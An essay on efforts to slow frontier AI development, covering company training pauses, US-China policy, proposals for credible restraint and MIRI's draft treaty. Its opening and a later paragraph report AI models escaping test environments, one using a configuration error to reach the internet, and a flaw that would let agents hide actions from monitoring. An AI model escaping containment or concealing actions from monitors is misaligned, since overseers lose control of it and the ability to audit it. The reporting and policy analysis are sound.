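Companies have done more than governments to slow themselves down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its isolated testing environment. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It spent the 11-day pause tightening security and having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

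Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and says it may wait longer. It attributes the delay to caution, not to an incident. It has also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose, which would be far longer.

The companies have also made public promises to each other. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access like that of employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and supported giving evaluators access. Employees of the leading laboratories have published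 an open letter on the subject.

Yet in February 2026 Anthropic had removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer promised to stop when a competitor was close behind. The two decisions can be reconciled because the obligation it dropped was open-ended and could have made it lose its position, whereas Anthropic controls the length of the delays it later accepted. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

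Most of these pauses were not forbearance, because they did not depend on what a rival did. OpenAI was repairing its own defences, much as Germany withdrew the sawback bayonet to protect its own soldiers. Anthropic's delay is closer to Osgood's scheme, because the company took a limited step alone, announced it publicly and hoped others would follow. OpenAI has described the obstacle to going further, which is that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories are working to comparable standards.

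Evaluators inside the companies could supply some of that knowledge. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. An American company might accept METR's word about a competitor, but the Chinese government would have less reason to trust an American nonprofit that works by invitation.

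Some observers doubt that the companies are slowing down in any useful sense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can set a good example on safety, and that this draws competitors into both the race to superintelligence and a contest over safety. Scientific American reported that the computer scientist Mark Riedl accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI. The pauses delayed the companies, which counts against the charge that they are only publicity. But they are weak evidence that anyone would give up a bid for superintelligence, because each company intends to carry on.

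### Why have Washington and Beijing not slowed down?

Neither the United States nor China has offered to slow AI development. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said "we have to watch it", according to VOA. China has called for AI to remain under human control but does not appear to have proposed a limit on its own progress. The dialogue the two governments began in September deals with AI's risks, but both intend to keep developing the technology.

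American policy also makes a bargain unattractive to China. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though it has licensed some sales. Amodei wants tighter controls alongside coordination on safety, and supports three bills to that effect. If Beijing agreed to pause while these controls remained, it might be accepting permanent second place. Chinese diplomats have made a similar complaint about the pledge on satellite tests.

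The United States would have trouble keeping such a bargain anyway, because private companies run its most advanced projects. Unless the government has the power to halt development, an American promise of restraint would depend largely on the goodwill of those companies. Amodei has asked Congress to give the government the authority to temporarily halt the development of dangerous models, though having that authority would not commit the United States to using it. The Business Times reported that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely, and one House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a ban on superintelligence.

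### Could the leader promise not to abuse its lead?

Patell and Guest, of the AI policy institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, start from a world in which nobody holds back from building powerful AI. They ask how the United States could avoid a preventive war, meaning an attack by a rival that expects to be at the United States' mercy later. By "restraint" they mean that the United States would not threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if powerful AI enabled it to. The United States could still pursue a decisive lead.

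But an aggressive government would make the same promise. Suppose that dominating others is worth 100 to an aggressive state, while a restrained state expects to gain only 10 from developing AI in peace. Both would need to avoid being attacked first. The United States could not prove its good intentions by accepting a large loss in advance, because an aggressive government would accept a loss of up to 100, and a restrained one only up to 10.

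A state can send a better signal by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word. Public promises work this way, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state might not care about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the promise. To deter a determined aggressor, the assets would have to be worth more than world domination, and money might lose much of its value if AI made the country much richer.

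Another option is to make abuse impossible, for example by training AI systems to refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable. Each system would also have to build successors that refused, and inventions it produced for peaceful purposes could still serve as weapons. Leaders also change, and a promise that was sincere under one administration may not be under the next.

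Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive lead and want to use it. Real rivals are likely to be less certain on both points, and may expect to catch up eventually. For them, several imperfect measures together might be enough to make war look like the worse gamble. This could lower the pressure on a government to bid out of fear. It would do little to prevent bids made out of ambition, and a leader that had reassured its rivals could continue towards superintelligence more safely.

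### The opposite route, starting from a treaty

Scher and colleagues want to prevent the lead from arising. Their draft agreement has fifteen articles, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a *Summary* of it. The United States and China would form an executive council that decides unanimously, and a technical body would track chips, inspect sites and adjust the thresholds. The draft restricts research as well as training, because better methods would let developers reach the same result with fewer chips. It also forbids work that would make the limits harder to verify, such as training methods that spread a run over many locations. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, four times the notice required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

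The draft addresses several weaknesses of an unwritten limit. Someone would be responsible for updating the limit as technology advanced, and inspectors would check what satellites cannot see. To protect secrets, the technical body's staff would examine sensitive data under supervision at the developer's site. The United States and China would press other states to join, which matters because Scher and colleagues expect a halt by those two countries alone to gain only a couple of years.

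The obstacle to an agreement against building superintelligence is that it would halt the most valuable part of AI development from the first day. The binding agreements that Washington and Moscow reached in 1963 and 1972 left out what each valued most. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement on superintelligence would mean giving up the American lead, cost industry heavily and risk leaking secrets, and that governments currently lack the political will for it.

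Their path to the treaty nevertheless begins with modest political commitments. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials, disclose some facts about their most important systems and warn each other before major training runs. Negotiated limits would follow. The incident channel announced in September belongs to the second stage, although the governments have not made the joint promise in the first.

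### If nobody may sabotage, what deters a bid?

A norm against sabotage and a norm against bidding could undermine each other. MAIM, the proposal to deter bids by threatening sabotage, depends on states being willing to attack. If they promised never to attack, a bidder would have less to fear. The promise would also protect the leading project, so the country behind would have good reason to refuse.

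Even without sabotage, a rival could answer a bid by starting its own. The 1958 testing moratorium worked this way, and a government could similarly promise to limit the size of its training runs as long as others did the same. The threat would deter a bid if the rival could catch up quickly, but not if the rival had too few chips to respond or the bid was about to succeed when the rival learned of it.

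Article XII of MIRI's draft lets a state respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military action. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly, limit the damage and stop once the project stopped. The executive council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. But the council acts unanimously, so if the United States attacked a Chinese site, both governments would presumably have to agree on the finding. The draft would also gather large groups of chips at a few known places, which would make them easier to inspect and to bomb.

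States could join the two promises into one bargain, in which each agreed not to damage the other's AI facilities as long as those facilities stayed below an agreed limit. A bank's data centre would be safe, while a site that hosted a forbidden training run would lose its protection. This would preserve some deterrence, but a government caught tampering with a rival's computers could claim that it had been stopping a bid for superintelligence. The rival could disprove this only by showing that government what the computers had been doing, and governments tend to refuse that kind of access even when they have nothing to hide.
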